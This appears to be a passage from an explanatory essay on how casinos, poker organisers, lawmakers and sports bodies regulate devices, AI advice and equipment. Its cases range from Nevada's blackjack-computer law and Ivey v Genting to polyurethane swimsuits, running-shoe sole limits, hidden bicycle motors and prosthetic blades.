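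Burnham suggested limiting how often players could leave the table, much as baseball limits a coach's visits to the pitcher. Officials could count the trips without knowing what anyone said. The WSOP instead regulated the help itself. From 2025, its Rule 64 barred players and spectators anywhere in the tournament room from using charts, apps, AI or other electronic assistance that could give a player an advantage. Spectators also could not coach players live, by speech or text. Effel compared the new rule to a ban on bringing notes into an exam.

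This closed the gap between hands but left an exception. In Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?*, Burnham found that players could still use the Caesars sports betting app during a hand, which gives anyone seen using a phone an excuse. He gave the exception his vote for the stupidest rule. It protects business for Caesars, which hosts the event.

The main rule change that Card Player reported for 2026 dealt with outside companies' payments tied to a player's result. The device rules seem to have stayed mostly the same. Most other card rooms take their rules from the Poker Tournament Directors Association (2019), which barred betting apps and charts for players with live hands years before the laptop dispute.

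### Catching bots and advice

Online poker sites can monitor a player's computer, play or money. iPoker monitors the programs running while its client is open but says it does not see browsing history. This monitoring would not reveal an adviser on a separate phone. ACR Poker prohibits remote-access tools and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can hide what else is running on the real one. A first offence brings a warning, and later ones can lead to suspension, a ban or loss of funds.

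Solver companies can help detect cheating, since their records might show that a customer looked up a hand while playing it. ACR Poker (October 2026) describes continuing cooperation with one such company, GTO Wizard. GGPoker also worked with GTO Wizard to close 31 accounts, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. Holz, who represents GGPoker on integrity, said the players would also be barred from the WSOP, which GGPoker's owner had bought. GGPoker itself had not confirmed this.

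Monitoring play works best against the most extreme cheating. GGPoker's new check compares each decision with the cards the opponent actually held. In the example above, Ann bluffs a third of the time, so Ben is right two times in three if he always folds his middling hands, and half the time if he calls at random with half of them. Someone who can see Ann's cards is right every time, and no honest style gets near that rate over many hands.

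The same check would probably fail to catch Ben if he used a solver. A solver has no access to Ann's cards either, so on these hands it would be right about as often as an honest player. GGPoker uses separate checks for real-time assistance and bots, but like other operators it has reason to keep the details private, because cheats would study them. Honest players then have little way to know how often the checks accuse the wrong person.

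Published figures on poker bots are patchy. 888poker closed 161 accounts for using bots in 2023 and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers, according to Pilkington (2026), in *Latest Gambling News*. That is about $89 per customer, or roughly $2,250 per closed account. The refunds show that bots cost ordinary players money, but the figures don't include how many bots went undetected or how many accounts were closed by mistake.

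Regulators don't necessarily fill this gap. The Gambling Commission requires British operators to explain their policies on cheating and recovered funds, and at a minimum to tell customers that cheats will lose their accounts. The Commission accepts in its guidance that the explanation of recovered funds won't cover every scenario. An operator can meet these requirements without publishing how many people it caught.

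Refunds also depend on what the site can still seize. In the hidden-card scandal, one site had reportedly banned a suspicious account earlier, confiscated $100,000 and repaid the cheated players. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reported that Americas Cardroom, now called ACR Poker, refused refunds. After the money had left its control, GGPoker traced funds to a cryptocurrency wallet and asked the exchange Coinbase to restrict the account where it believed the money had gone.

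## Casinos and the ban on devices

Nevada lets blackjack players count cards mentally but makes it a felony to count them with a phone. Casinos can't justify this ban by saying that devices spoil a test of skill between players, as poker sites can about live advice. Lawmakers made the distinction largely because of events in Nevada between 1977 and 1985.

### One count, done twice

Blackjack players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. High cards help the player, mainly because an ace with a ten or a face card usually pays the player one and a half times the bet, while a dealer with the same hand wins only the bet. Low cards help the dealer, who must draw until reaching a fixed total and goes over less often when many low cards remain.

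Players using the best-known counting system add one for every card from 2 to 6, subtract one for every ten, court card or ace, and ignore the rest. Suppose the first twelve cards from a fresh deck are 5, 3, king, 6, 9, 2, 4, queen, 6, 8, 5 and 7. Seven are low and two are high, so the count is plus five. High cards were 20 of the original 52 (38%) and are now 18 of the remaining 40 (45%). The chance that the next two cards are an ace and a ten-value card has risen from 4.8% to 7.2%.

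Counters divide the count by the fraction of the deck that remains, which gives 6.5 in this example. By a common rule of thumb, each point adds about half a percent of the bet to the player's expected return. If the casino started with an advantage of half a percent, the player now has an advantage of about 2.75%. A player who has been betting $10 a hand can raise the bet to $100 and make about $2.75 on average.

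Given the same twelve cards, a phone could tally every rank separately, calculate the 7.2% exactly and recommend the best play for each hand. Nevada defines cheating as altering the elements of chance, the method of selection or the criteria that determine the result. Neither the counter nor the phone alters any of these.

### From the first hidden computer to a felony

The first hidden computer predicted where a roulette ball would land. Casinos accept bets for a while after the ball starts to spin, which gives a player time to measure its speed. Schnell-Davis recounts that in 1961 Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, both mathematicians at MIT, took a computer the size of a cigarette packet to Las Vegas. Shannon timed the wheel, and a partner with a hidden earpiece heard a musical tone that indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on.

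The prediction only had to be slightly better than chance to make a profit. An American wheel has 38 pockets, and a winning number pays 35 to 1. Someone who bets on five neighbouring numbers wins 13.2% of the time by chance and needs to win 13.9% of the time to break even. The team won little money but showed that the device worked. Thorp then moved on to blackjack and invented card counting, which he found easier without a machine.

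Other players preferred to use a computer. On 11 May 1977, casinos at Lake Tahoe detained several blackjack players who kept winning although they did not bet like card counters. Two of them had a sealed electronic box strapped to the thigh, and a third had a radio receiver in the heel of her shoe. Police charged the players with bunco steering, a kind of swindling. Neither the police nor the Nevada Gaming Commission could work out what the boxes did, so the commission sent them to the FBI. Five months later the FBI reported that they were just computers programmed with blackjack strategy, and the authorities had to drop the charges.

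New Jersey's casino regulator was the first to act, in 1983, when it prohibited players at table games from using electronic or mechanical aids to track cards or analyse strategy. A player who broke the rule could lose their winnings and be permanently barred from the state's casinos, but could not go to prison.

Nevada's casinos had meanwhile learned that confiscating the computers did little, because players bought new ones. Two rural casinos reported losses of $160,000 and $85,000. Senators introduced a bill on 9 May 1985, and it was in force by 1 July. Their first draft covered only card games, which would have left roulette computers legal, but the senate removed that limit the next day. UPI's *Blackjack Devices to Count Cards Barred by Nevada Assembly* (1985) reported a maximum penalty of ten years in prison for using the devices, which cost up to $3,000.

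The courts soon had to decide what the law meant by "any device". Phillip Anderson, arrested at the Westward Ho casino with a computer in his shoes, persuaded a district court that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague. In *Sheriff v. Anderson* (1987), the Nevada Supreme Court rejected that argument in his case, writing, "Whatever else it may include, the term certainly includes computers." The court acknowledged that the term might be vague in other circumstances but did not rule on them.

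### Drafting a ban

| | New Jersey, 1983 | Nevada, 1985 | New Jersey, 1991 | Nevada today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Electronic, electrical or mechanical | Any | Electronic, electrical or mechanical, and made specifically to gain an advantage | Similar to New Jersey's, plus software |
| Possession with intent to use | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Helpers | Covered | Only as conspirators | Covered | Covered |
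| Exceptions | By permission of the regulator | By permission of the regulator | None | Parts of an approved game, or by permission of the regulator |

Nevada's ban on "any device" was broad enough to be hard to evade, but it also meant that people could break the law by accident. In 1987 regulators expressly allowed handwritten records of baccarat and roulette results, which implied that other handwritten notes were illegal. Read literally, the law banned keno players from writing on their betting slips, even with pencils that the casino handed out. On the same reading, it banned security cameras, which another Nevada regulation required casinos to have. New Jersey's narrower wording of 1991 avoided these problems, and Nevada adopted much of it in 2011.

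A ban on using or possessing devices also has to cover computers outside the casino. In December 1994 Ron Harris, an engineer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, ran a prediction program while an accomplice at Caesars Palace read him the cards from a video poker machine by telephone. Harris used the cards to work out where the machine was in its cycle of random numbers. The accomplice switched the machine to keno, pressed the button when Harris told him to, and won $10,000. He had no illegal device on him, Harris was not in the casino, and state officials decided they could not bring a case.

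The pair then won a $100,000 keno jackpot in Atlantic City, with Harris working from a hotel room upstairs. New Jersey's law covered helpers, so prosecutors could charge both men, but the penalty was similar to that for a traffic offence. The state made the offence a serious crime in 2002. Schnell-Davis treats the Caesars case as evidence that Nevada needed to cover helpers too. The gap in Nevada's law may have been a little narrower than he suggests, because the 1985 act also punished people who conspired to break it, whether or not they used a device themselves.

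In 2011 Nevada changed its law to cover remote helpers. It made assisting a device user a crime, and it required only that the game be in a casino, not the person with the device. The second change created the problem with practice apps described earlier, because it removed the words that had limited the offence to device use on the premises.

A law like New Jersey's, which covers only devices used during a game, has a different weakness. Harris could have switched off his computer before his accomplice filled in the keno slips, then argued that he had not used it during the winning game. To prevent this, Schnell-Davis proposed counting a series of games as a single game if earlier ones affect later ones. Under this definition, all the blackjack hands dealt between two shuffles are part of the same game.

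The exceptions to the ban caused an unusual problem in 2010, when the manufacturer Shuffle Master sought approval for Dealer Bluff Six Card Poker. In this game, a machine read the dealer's cards and told the dealer how much to bet, sometimes as a bluff. Regulators thought this fairer than leaving bluffs to the dealer, who might give them away or collude with a player. But the machine analysed betting strategy during a game, which the 1985 law prohibited. The state's attorney general advised the regulators to follow the statute's wording, whatever the legislature had meant. The regulators gave conditional approval, and the casino industry asked for a new law.

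The 2011 rewrite exempted devices that formed part of an approved game. It also defined "advantage" as a benefit gained from information that the game did not make available. That definition suited Dealer Bluff, but a blackjack computer uses only the cards on the table, which the game does make available. Read literally, the definition legalised blackjack computers, which Nevada had passed the law to ban. Schnell-Davis pointed this out in 2012. He doubted that any judge would accept the literal reading, but feared that one might strike the law down as too vague.

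Two years later, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 10* (2013), introduced on behalf of the Gaming Control Board, deleted the definition without giving a reason or replacing it. The bill also added software to the banned devices and extended the ban to any game offered by a licensed operator or its affiliate. That wording appears to include licensed online poker, so someone in Nevada who consults a solver during a hand may risk prosecution as well as a closed account.

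The current statute, as the Nevada Legislature publishes it, makes a first offence a category C felony, which generally means one to five years in prison. The court must also order the offender to pay any profit to the state.

### The casino's own computers

Casinos also use computers to track the cards. In the early 1990s, surveillance staff began typing the cards and bets from suspicious games into programs that identified likely counters. Later systems read the cards automatically as the dealer drew them. Nevada casinos can ask counters to leave, but New Jersey casinos cannot bar them and shuffle early instead, which resets the count.

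A casino that knows the count can also shuffle whenever the deck favours the players and keep dealing when it does not. In *Casino Countermeasures* (2019), the gambling-law scholar I. Nelson Rose gives an example from the gambling theorist David Sklansky that uses only aces. In a fresh single deck, the chance that the next card is an ace is 7.7%. If the first 13 cards include no aces, the chance rises to 10.3%, and the dealer shuffles. If they include two, it falls to 5.1%, and the dealer keeps dealing. Everyone at the table, including players who do not count cards, therefore often gets worse odds than a fresh deck gives and never gets better ones.

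Regulators and courts were slow to object to early shuffling by casinos. *Card Counting by Casinos* (Rose, 2020) reports that in 1986 a Nevada official wrote, with the Gaming Control Board's permission, that early shuffling did not alter random selection. In 1993 a New Jersey court let a casino shuffle early to defend against a single card counter, provided that the shuffle affected everyone at the table equally. Rose warns that a casino that shuffled early routinely to improve its odds could face a fraud suit, and notes that a federal court had refused to dismiss a claim from a player who found an extra five of spades in the deck.

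A casino's use of a computer to time the shuffle should be easier to condemn, since Nevada's device law applies to "any person". In 2004 John Allen sued the Eldorado casino, the Gaming Control Board and Bally Gaming, the manufacturer of MindPlay, a table that tracked cards and bets. He alleged that MindPlay had counted cards while he played and signaled the dealer when to shuffle. Bally replied that the system could not do this, and in May 2005 the judge dismissed the case as meritless. The ruling therefore did not establish that a casino may use a computer in this way.

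The Gaming Control Board approved MindPlay the same month, on condition that casino staff see the count only after a delay of eight hands. Schnell-Davis thought the delay guaranteed that nobody could use the count to time a shuffle. That seems right for a single deck, which would be nearly finished by then, but with six or eight decks an old count would still be a rough guide to the remaining cards.

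The official summary of the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 218*, the 2011 rewrite, refers to an advantage for a person "participating in or operating a game", so lawmakers were evidently thinking of the house as well as players. The Board's chairman told Schnell-Davis in 2012 that shuffling to suit the house was probably against the regulations even without a device. A Nevada casino may therefore use a computer to look for card counters, but is probably not allowed to use one to decide when to shuffle.

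Some people think even this leaves players with a poor deal. Carr (2021), a professor of business law, argues that since every casino has a house advantage, it seems only fair to let players use an advantage too. But players can work out the house advantage from the posted rules before they sit down, and they accept it when they choose to play. Carr's argument is stronger against a casino that changes the odds during play without telling anyone.

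Casinos now have much better tools for deciding whom to exclude. In *Treasure Island Las Vegas Uses AI To Flag Advantage Players*, Chaffin (2026) reported in October that the casino had begun using an AI system on its table games as well as its slot machines. OPTX, the local company that supplies the system, had recently helped another casino identify a slot player who won almost $2.4 million at a rate described as "statistically implausible". Chaffin points out that players who find such an edge are not cheating. The system apparently flags successful players generally, some of whom will just have been lucky. A casino that excludes a lucky customer by mistake loses a little business and may never discover the error.

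### Whether the phone makes it worse

Adam Kolber, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, thinks the distinction between counting cards in one's head and counting them with a phone has no good moral basis. In *Blackjack and Cognitive Enhancement*, he accepts that casinos lobbied for device laws to protect their revenue, but asks what could justify severely punishing someone for doing with technology what is legal without it. He compares the question to the debate about drugs that improve concentration, where people often accept treatments that restore normal ability but dislike those that raise it above normal. He considers two possible justifications for treating the device differently and finds both inadequate.

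One common reply is that a chess player may think but may not consult an engine. A reader of the legal blog Overlawyered (2013) made this comparison in response to Kolber and considered the answer obvious. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because casinos, unlike chess tournaments, are not trying to find out who plays best.

Secrecy does not distinguish using a device from counting cards unaided either. Device users hide their computers, and skilled counters disguise what they are doing because casinos would otherwise throw them out.

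A better reply is that to punish card counters, the state would have to let people add up their own cards while forbidding them to add up everybody else's. Kolber, in *Two Views of First Amendment Thought Privacy*, argues that such a law might violate the freedom of thought that the US Constitution protects. He accepts that a right based on control over one's own body might protect the mental count but not the device. This gives lawmakers a good reason not to punish counters, but it does not show that device users have done anything worse. Kolber also notes that a right based on the search for truth might protect both the mental count and the device.

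The other good reply is about how many people could count cards well. Counting well takes long practice, and most people who try it make mistakes, but as Rose observes, a computer could let anyone play perfectly. Casinos can tolerate a few experts, and may even profit from amateurs who think they are experts, but if every customer had a reliable adviser, casinos would have to change the rules of blackjack or stop offering it. That would take away a game ordinary players enjoy. Device users were also hard to spot, as the Lake Tahoe casinos found, and before 1985 the threat of losing a computer did not stop them.

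These arguments support a ban and some penalty beyond being thrown out, but not prison for a tourist's first offence. Casinos can also do a lot to prevent cheating without the criminal law. In November 2026, several Las Vegas poker rooms banned phones from the table, along with the small objects players place on their cards, according to PokerNews' *Las Vegas Poker Rooms Limit Cell Phone Use Amid Cheating Allegations* (2026). A dealer can easily see when a player breaks that rule, and a player who forgets it only has to put the phone away.

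### The British approach

Britain has no law banning such devices. In March 2004 three people won more than £1 million at roulette in two days at the Ritz Club in London. Schnell-Davis, relying mainly on a book about gambling scams, writes that they used a laser tracker and a computer built into a mobile phone, and that their leader chose London over Las Vegas because the device was legal in Britain. Police arrested all three, then released them and returned the money after concluding that they had not cheated. Thorp had used much the same physics but had won too little to involve the police.

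Parliament replaced the old gambling laws the following year. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes it an offence to cheat at gambling or to help somebody else cheat, punishable by up to two years in prison. Cheating may include deception or interference with the game, and it need not improve the cheat's chances. The section does not mention devices or define cheating any further.

The UK Supreme Court considered the meaning of "cheating" in *Ivey v Genting* (2017). Phil Ivey, an American poker player, won about £7.7 million in 2012 playing a form of baccarat at Crockfords, a London casino. The pattern on the backs of the cards was not quite symmetrical. Ivey's companion asked the dealer to turn certain cards round, supposedly for luck, and the dealer did so without realising that this marked the most valuable ones. When the casino used the same cards again, Ivey could tell from the edge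 of the next card whether it was a valuable one. Crockfords refused to pay, and he sued.

The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed he had not cheated. The Supreme Court held that he had cheated anyway, because cheating at gambling does not require dishonesty. It declined to give a full definition, but said that cheating normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper, given the nature and rules of the game. Ivey had in effect arranged the deck by getting the dealer to do it for him.

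Ivey carried no machine, so a law like Nevada's would not have covered him. The British offence can cover new tricks without amendment, and Parliament does not have to decide what counts as a device, but players may not know in advance what is illegal. Nevada's courts have been less willing to accept this uncertainty. In 1989 the state's Supreme Court found its cheating statute too vague to apply to "handle-popping", a way of pulling a slot machine's handle so that the reels stopped where the player wanted.

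It is unclear how British courts would treat a roulette computer today. The device does not interfere with the wheel, and its user does not have to lie to the dealer, which distinguishes it from Ivey's scheme. A court could still find its use improper because casinos do not expect customers to measure the ball with hidden equipment.

Smart glasses raise the same difficulty. *Smart Glasses Are Landing People With Criminal Charges Now* (Pero, 2026) reports that South Korean prosecutors have charged a man who wore smart glasses running his own AI app to a state exam for fire engineers. No comparable casino case seems to have become public. A blackjack player in Las Vegas who used such glasses to display the count would clearly break Nevada's law, because the app is software programmed to gain an advantage. In London, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that reading the count off a lens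 is cheating even though remembering it is not.

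## Sports and limits on equipment

Sports bodies have to decide how much of a performance may come from equipment. They can't forbid equipment the way Nevada forbids gambling devices, because a cyclist needs a bicycle and a runner needs shoes. World Athletics, which governs running, jumping and throwing, wants human effort to come before technology in its results, but also accepts that athletes want innovative shoes. Both aims appear in the same article of its shoe rules, published in Spanish as *Normativa de Zapatillas de Atletismo* (2026), and they conflict whenever a new shoe makes people faster.

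### Swimsuits and the ban on polyurethane

In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a swimsuit with polyurethane panels that squeezed the body into a smoother shape. Swimmers wearing it set 23 of the 25 new world records at that summer's Beijing Olympics, according to *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming* (Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García, 2019). Other manufacturers responded in 2009 with suits made entirely of polyurethane, and swimmers broke 43 world records at that year's world championships in Rome.

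Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the suits. Trinidad Morales and colleagues cite gains in the 50 metres freestyle of 1.5% to 3.5% for the 2008 suits and 5.5% for the 2009 ones, but they also cite a review of official times that found an average gain of only about 2%. Some experiments measured less drag in high-speed suits, while others found no significant difference. *Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* points out that starting blocks and pools also improved in the same period.

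The results after the ban are more convincing. RNZ (2011) reported that only two swimmers broke world records at the 2011 world championships. One of them, Sun Yang, broke a 1,500 metres record from 2001 that nobody had beaten while polyurethane suits were allowed, which fits the view that the suits helped most in sprints.

FINA, the swimming federation now called World Aquatics, first tried to control the suits with numerical limits. Its proposals for 2009 allowed a suit to be at most 1 mm thick and to add at most one newton of buoyancy, enough to hold up about 100 grams, according to Infobae's *FINA cracking down on swimsuit technology* (2021). In May it reviewed 348 suits from 21 manufacturers and rejected only ten, though it asked for changes to many others, according to RNZ's *FINA bans record-setting swimsuits* (2009). A thin polyurethane suit could apparently meet both limits and still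 compress the swimmer.

DW's *Competitive swimming* (2009) reported that FINA gave up on this approach in July and banned the material. The vote was 168 to 7, but the ban did not start until 2010, so swimmers could still wear the suits at the Rome championships. The German swimmer Paul Biedermann broke the 400 metres freestyle record there by a hundredth of a second. The National's *Records tainted by controversy* reported that he acknowledged his suit had improved his time by at least two seconds.

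Equal access, the principle that help is fair if every competitor can obtain it, would have been a weaker remedy. *The controversy of sports technology* recounts that unequal access was the main complaint in 2000, when Speedo planned to give an earlier suit only to swimmers it sponsored. By 2009 several companies sold fast suits, but each suit lost its compression after about six uses, so supplying every swimmer would have been expensive. Getting a suit onto a swimmer could also take two people up to 45 minutes. Even with equal access, FINA's records would still have depended a lot on the suits.

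The current rule, in World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2026), requires suits for pool races to be made of woven, knitted or braided fabric no more than 0.8 mm thick. The fabric's permeability must exceed 80 litres per square metre per second, a test that a solid sheet of polyurethane would fail. Men's suits may cover the body from the navel to the knee, and women's from the shoulders to the knee. A laboratory can check all this without putting a swimmer in the water or working out how much time the suit saves.

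The main drawback of this approach is that the rules must be detailed enough to stop manufacturers from getting round them. World Aquatics limits the upper part of a man's suit to nine seams and a woman's to eleven, because seams can use materials that are otherwise forbidden. It employs an expert who must have had no ties to a swimwear manufacturer for five years. From 2029 every suit must also carry an approval mark, and World Aquatics (2026) warns that swimmers without a compliant suit may be unable to compete.

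The ban also left existing records in place. Swimmers had set more than 250 world records between February 2008 and December 2009. FINA rejected proposals to list them separately or restore the earlier records, Swimming World reported. Swimmers in legal suits therefore had to beat times set in banned ones. Biedermann's 400 metres record lasted until 2025.

### Running shoes and the 40 mm sole

World Athletics lets shoe companies use new materials but limits how much of them they can put under the foot.

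| Event | Thickest sole allowed |
|---|---|
| Track races, jumps and javelin | 20 mm |
| Road races and all race walking | 40 mm |
| Cross-country | No limit since April 2026 |
| Mountain and trail races | No limit |
| Shot put, discus and hammer | Outside the shoe rules since April 2026 |

Inspectors measure the sole at two points, 12% and 75% of the way along the inside of the shoe. A road shoe may contain only one rigid plate, and no shoe may contain electronics or other "smart" technology. Athletes may still wear devices that give them information, such as a heart-rate or speed monitor.

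Modern racing shoes work mainly because their foam springs back well. *Advanced Footwear Technology in Distance Running* (Van Hooren, Vanwanseele and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foam returns 80% to 90% of the energy used to compress it, compared with 55% to 70% in ordinary shoes. The plate stores only about 2% as much energy as the foam, though it may help by spreading the load. The limit on thickness therefore probably matters more than the limit on plates. Neither limit stops a company from inventing a better foam, because World Athletics does not cap the energy a shoe returns.

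The shoes reduce the energy a runner uses at a given speed by about 2% to 4% on average. Race times improve by less, about 1% to 3%, because a faster runner faces more air resistance. Women gain more than men, perhaps because they run more slowly. Track spikes improve times by about 1% to 1.5%, and Van Hooren and colleagues suggest that this gain may be smaller partly because the soles are thinner. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell running shoes, but elite race results show similar improvements.

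Averages may hide large differences between runners. According to *Variability in Running Economy of Kenyan World-Class and European Amateur Male Runners* (Knopp, Muñiz-Pardos and colleagues, 2023), performances by runners just below elite level have ranged from 10% worse to 14% better than in traditional racing shoes. Much of that range is probably measurement error, since Van Hooren and colleagues found that negative effects nearly disappear in studies that average several measurements per runner. Some variation remains, so the same legal shoe can help one finalist more than another.

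In April 2026 the Kenyan runner Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first official marathon under two hours and 65 seconds faster than the world record, according to Michigan Public's *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe is first person to run sub-2-hour marathon* (2026). His Adidas shoes weighed less than 3.5 ounces (99 grams) each, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Athletes Smashed a Marathon Milestone*. Van Hooren and colleagues estimate that modern racing shoes cut men's times by roughly 0.6% to 1.7%. If that applies to Sawe, he would have run between about 2:00:13 and 2:01:34 in older-style shoes, missing the two-hour mark. The shoes explain less of his 65-second improvement on the record, because Kelvin Kiptum also wore modern shoes when he set the previous one.

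Besides the cap, World Athletics has an equal access rule, which requires that runners be able to buy a shoe before anyone races in it. In 2020 the shoe had to be on sale for four months beforehand, according to Athletics Illustrated (2026), but now any time before the first race is enough. Advance orders count, and the manufacturer need not restock a shoe that sells out. A company could therefore comply by selling a small batch shortly before a race.

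A "development shoe" is an approved prototype that doesn't have to be on sale. Sponsored athletes may race in one for up to 12 months, though not at the Olympics or World Athletics' own championships. Josh Kerr of Britain broke the 27-year-old mile record in London in 2026 in a Brooks shoe that the public could not yet buy. Athletics Illustrated concludes that shoes no longer have to go on sale, which overstates the change because ordinary models still must. It also notes that new shoe rules took effect six days before Sawe's run. The change that World Athletics (2026) announced in March let shot putters and discus and hammer throwers wear any shoes they like, so it did not help marathon runners.

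Manufacturers also need time to adapt when a limit changes. In 2021, World Athletics decided to lower the limit on track shoe soles to 20 mm from November 2024. It said it was waiting until then because manufacturers had invested in spikes with thicker soles (World Athletics, 2021).

Officials check shoes only after the race and may cut one open to inspect the inside. An athlete who wore an unapproved shoe loses the result. This violation is much easier to prove than a chess player's use of an accomplice, because the athlete is still wearing the shoes when the race ends.

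### Hidden motors in bicycles

A motor inside a bicycle is easier to condemn than a springy shoe, because the motor adds energy from a battery, while the shoe's foam only returns energy the runner put into it. An extra 50 watts from a motor gives a cyclist producing 350 watts 14% more power. Cycling's rule prohibits any hidden motor, so it does not need a numerical limit.

At the 2016 world championships in cyclo-cross (bicycle racing over mud and obstacles), inspectors found a motor in a bike belonging to the team of the Belgian rider Femke Van den Driessche. According to Daily Maverick (2025), the motor was in the tube below the saddle, and she could have controlled it by Bluetooth. Van den Driessche said that the bike was a friend's and that a mechanic had brought it by mistake. The UCI, cycling's international federation, banned her for six years. It did not have to show that she had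 ridden the bike, because the presence of such a bike at a race is an offence under its rules.

Inspectors had found the motor with a new magnetic scanner. They ran 3,773 such tests at that summer's Tour de France and found no motors, as Cycling Industry News' *Mechanical doping absent from Tour de France, says UCI* reported. In 2023 the UCI ran 997 tests at the Tour, all negative. It checked bikes with magnetic tablets before each stage and X-rayed some afterwards, including those of the stage winner and the race leader. By 2025 officials were checking up to 60 bikes a day, taking some apart, and using tips and race video to choose which to examine.

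These results are good evidence that motors are rare among the leaders of the Tour, where a cheat knows that officials will X-ray the winner's bike. They provide little evidence about smaller races. According to road.cc, officials tested no bikes for motors at the Volta a Catalunya, a leading week-long race, from 2021 to 2023, and only four at the 2023 Milan–San Remo. The UCI had claimed before the 2024 Tour that it was "impossible to slip through the net", but that could only be true at races where officials tested bikes. Writing the ban costs almost nothing, but enforcing it requires the UCI to pay for inspections every day, even if nobody is cheating.

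### Pistorius, Leeper and the prosthetic leg

Sports bodies can't apply a general cap as easily to a prosthesis, because the athlete can't run without it. They have to ask whether it only replaces what the athlete lacks or adds something more. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes between athletes and federations, has considered this question twice, in cases involving sprinters who were missing both lower legs.

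Oscar Pistorius, a South African 400 metres runner, ran on curved carbon-fibre blades. World Athletics, then called the IAAF, prohibited devices with springs or other parts that gave an advantage over athletes without them. Scientists in Cologne found that he used about 25% less energy than able-bodied runners at the same speed, and in January 2008 the IAAF declared him ineligible.

The court overturned this decision in May. It required the IAAF to show that the blades more likely than not gave Pistorius a net advantage. The Cologne tests had measured him running in a straight line at full speed and left out the start, where blades are a handicap. Scientists working for Pistorius had found that he used about as much oxygen as other good runners. The IAAF had shown at most that the blades helped during part of the race.

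The ruling covered only Pistorius and that model of blade. He did not run fast enough to qualify for the Beijing Olympics that summer, but he reached the 400 metres semi-final in London four years later. Two of the scientists who had supported his case later argued that the light blades let him swing his legs much faster and gave him a large advantage, but their former colleagues disagreed.

In 2015 World Athletics, then called the IAAF, began requiring athletes to prove that their prostheses gave them no overall advantage. The American sprinter Blake Leeper challenged the rule. In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that putting this burden on athletes was unlawful because it discriminated against disabled people. It still ruled against Leeper, because World Athletics had proved that his blades gave him an overall advantage by making him several inches taller than he would have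 been with biological legs. Longer legs can help a sprinter cover more ground with each step.

The method is simpler than measuring a whole race, but it depends on how tall Leeper would have been with biological legs. Officials had to estimate this from other parts of his body, using a formula from Paralympic sport, and an error of a few centimetres could decide whether an athlete has a career. Leeper's lawyers objected that the formula came from measurements of white and Asian people and might be wrong for a Black athlete.

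Individual rulings are fairer than a ban on all prostheses, but they are slow and need expensive experts, who may still disagree. Each ruling also applies only to one athlete and one set of equipment. World Athletics has since issued separate regulations on mechanical aids, dated March 2022 in its *Book of Rules*.

### Electronics that replace skill

Swimsuits and shoes change how much an athlete's body can do. Electronics can also take over timing and judgement that the driver or player would otherwise supply.

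In motor racing, traction control cuts the engine's power when the driven wheels start to spin. A driver without it has to feel the slip and ease off the accelerator. Formula One banned traction control and several other driver aids for 1994, but officials then had to find forbidden functions in software that each team had written. That year investigators found a program for automatic race starts in the Benetton team's car, behind an option that did not appear on the menu. They could not prove that anyone had used the program, so the team was not punished for it.

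Formula One gave up enforcing its ban on traction control in 2001 and made the system legal. It banned the system again in 2008, when every car had to use the same electronic control unit. The teams no longer supplied their own software, so officials knew what it could do and could enforce the ban. But the standard unit also ended competition between the teams' engineers over that part of the car.

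Supporters of distance devices in golf argued that they replaced very little skill. Caddies already carried books of measured distances, so a laser rangefinder mostly saved them from looking for a marker and counting paces. The PGA Championship, one of the four biggest men's tournaments, has allowed rangefinders since 2021, and the PGA Tour tried them for several weeks in 2025, both mainly to speed up play. A rangefinder still may not adjust the distance for slope, because golfers are expected to judge the effect of a hill themselves.

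Baseball players may read the other team's signals by eye but not with a camera, much as a gambler may legally count cards in his head but not with a phone. The catcher uses hand signals to tell the pitcher what to throw next, and an opposing runner on second base who works them out may warn the batter. In 2017, the Houston Astros read the signals using a camera and a screen near the dugout, then banged on a rubbish bin to tell the batter what was coming. They won the World Series that year.

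Major League Baseball learned the details of the Astros' scheme to steal catchers' signals with a camera only after a former Astros pitcher described it to reporters in 2019. The league fined the team $5 million, took away draft picks and suspended two senior staff for a year. The players had received immunity in return for evidence, and the team kept its title. In 2022 the league let catchers send their choice of pitch through a device that plays it aloud in the pitcher's cap, so teams that use it don't have to show a signal that a camera could record. This protects the pitcher more reliably than a threat of punishment, but it also prevents runners from reading the signal themselves, which is legal.

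The shooting game *Counter-Strike 2* has a similar problem with keyboards. Players shoot accurately only when they are nearly still, so a player moving left has to release one key and tap the opposite one at the right moment to stop. Some new keyboards handle the switch automatically, even if the player has not released the first key. In August 2024 the game's developer, Valve, banned scripts and hardware that perform several actions from one key press, and said it might remove suspected users from a match. Valve cannot inspect players' keyboards at home and has to infer the use of these features from the timing of key presses, so it could suspect a very precise player. Because the evidence is uncertain, removal from one match is a sensible penalty.

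### AI advice during play

Older rules on devices and communication cover much of the AI advice an athlete might want. For example, a golfer who asks a chatbot which club to use breaks the rule against club recommendations. Runners may wear a watch that shows their pace, but not one that lets a coach talk to them during the race.

In team sports the advice usually goes to the coaches, whose job is to make decisions for the players. In August 2025 the National Football League and Microsoft gave every team new sideline tablets with a tool that finds earlier plays in the game by criteria such as field position. The coach still chooses the next play. In January 2026 FIFA and the computer maker Lenovo announced an AI assistant for all 48 teams at that summer's football World Cup, meant for analysis before and after matches. Supplying it to every team meant that richer federations were not the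 only ones with such a tool, though they could still employ better analysts to use it.

In September 2025 the Oakland Ballers, a minor-league baseball team, let an AI system make the manager's decisions for a game, such as when to change the pitcher. The players still had to hit and throw the ball without help. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the manager counts as a competitor, a question baseball had never needed to settle.

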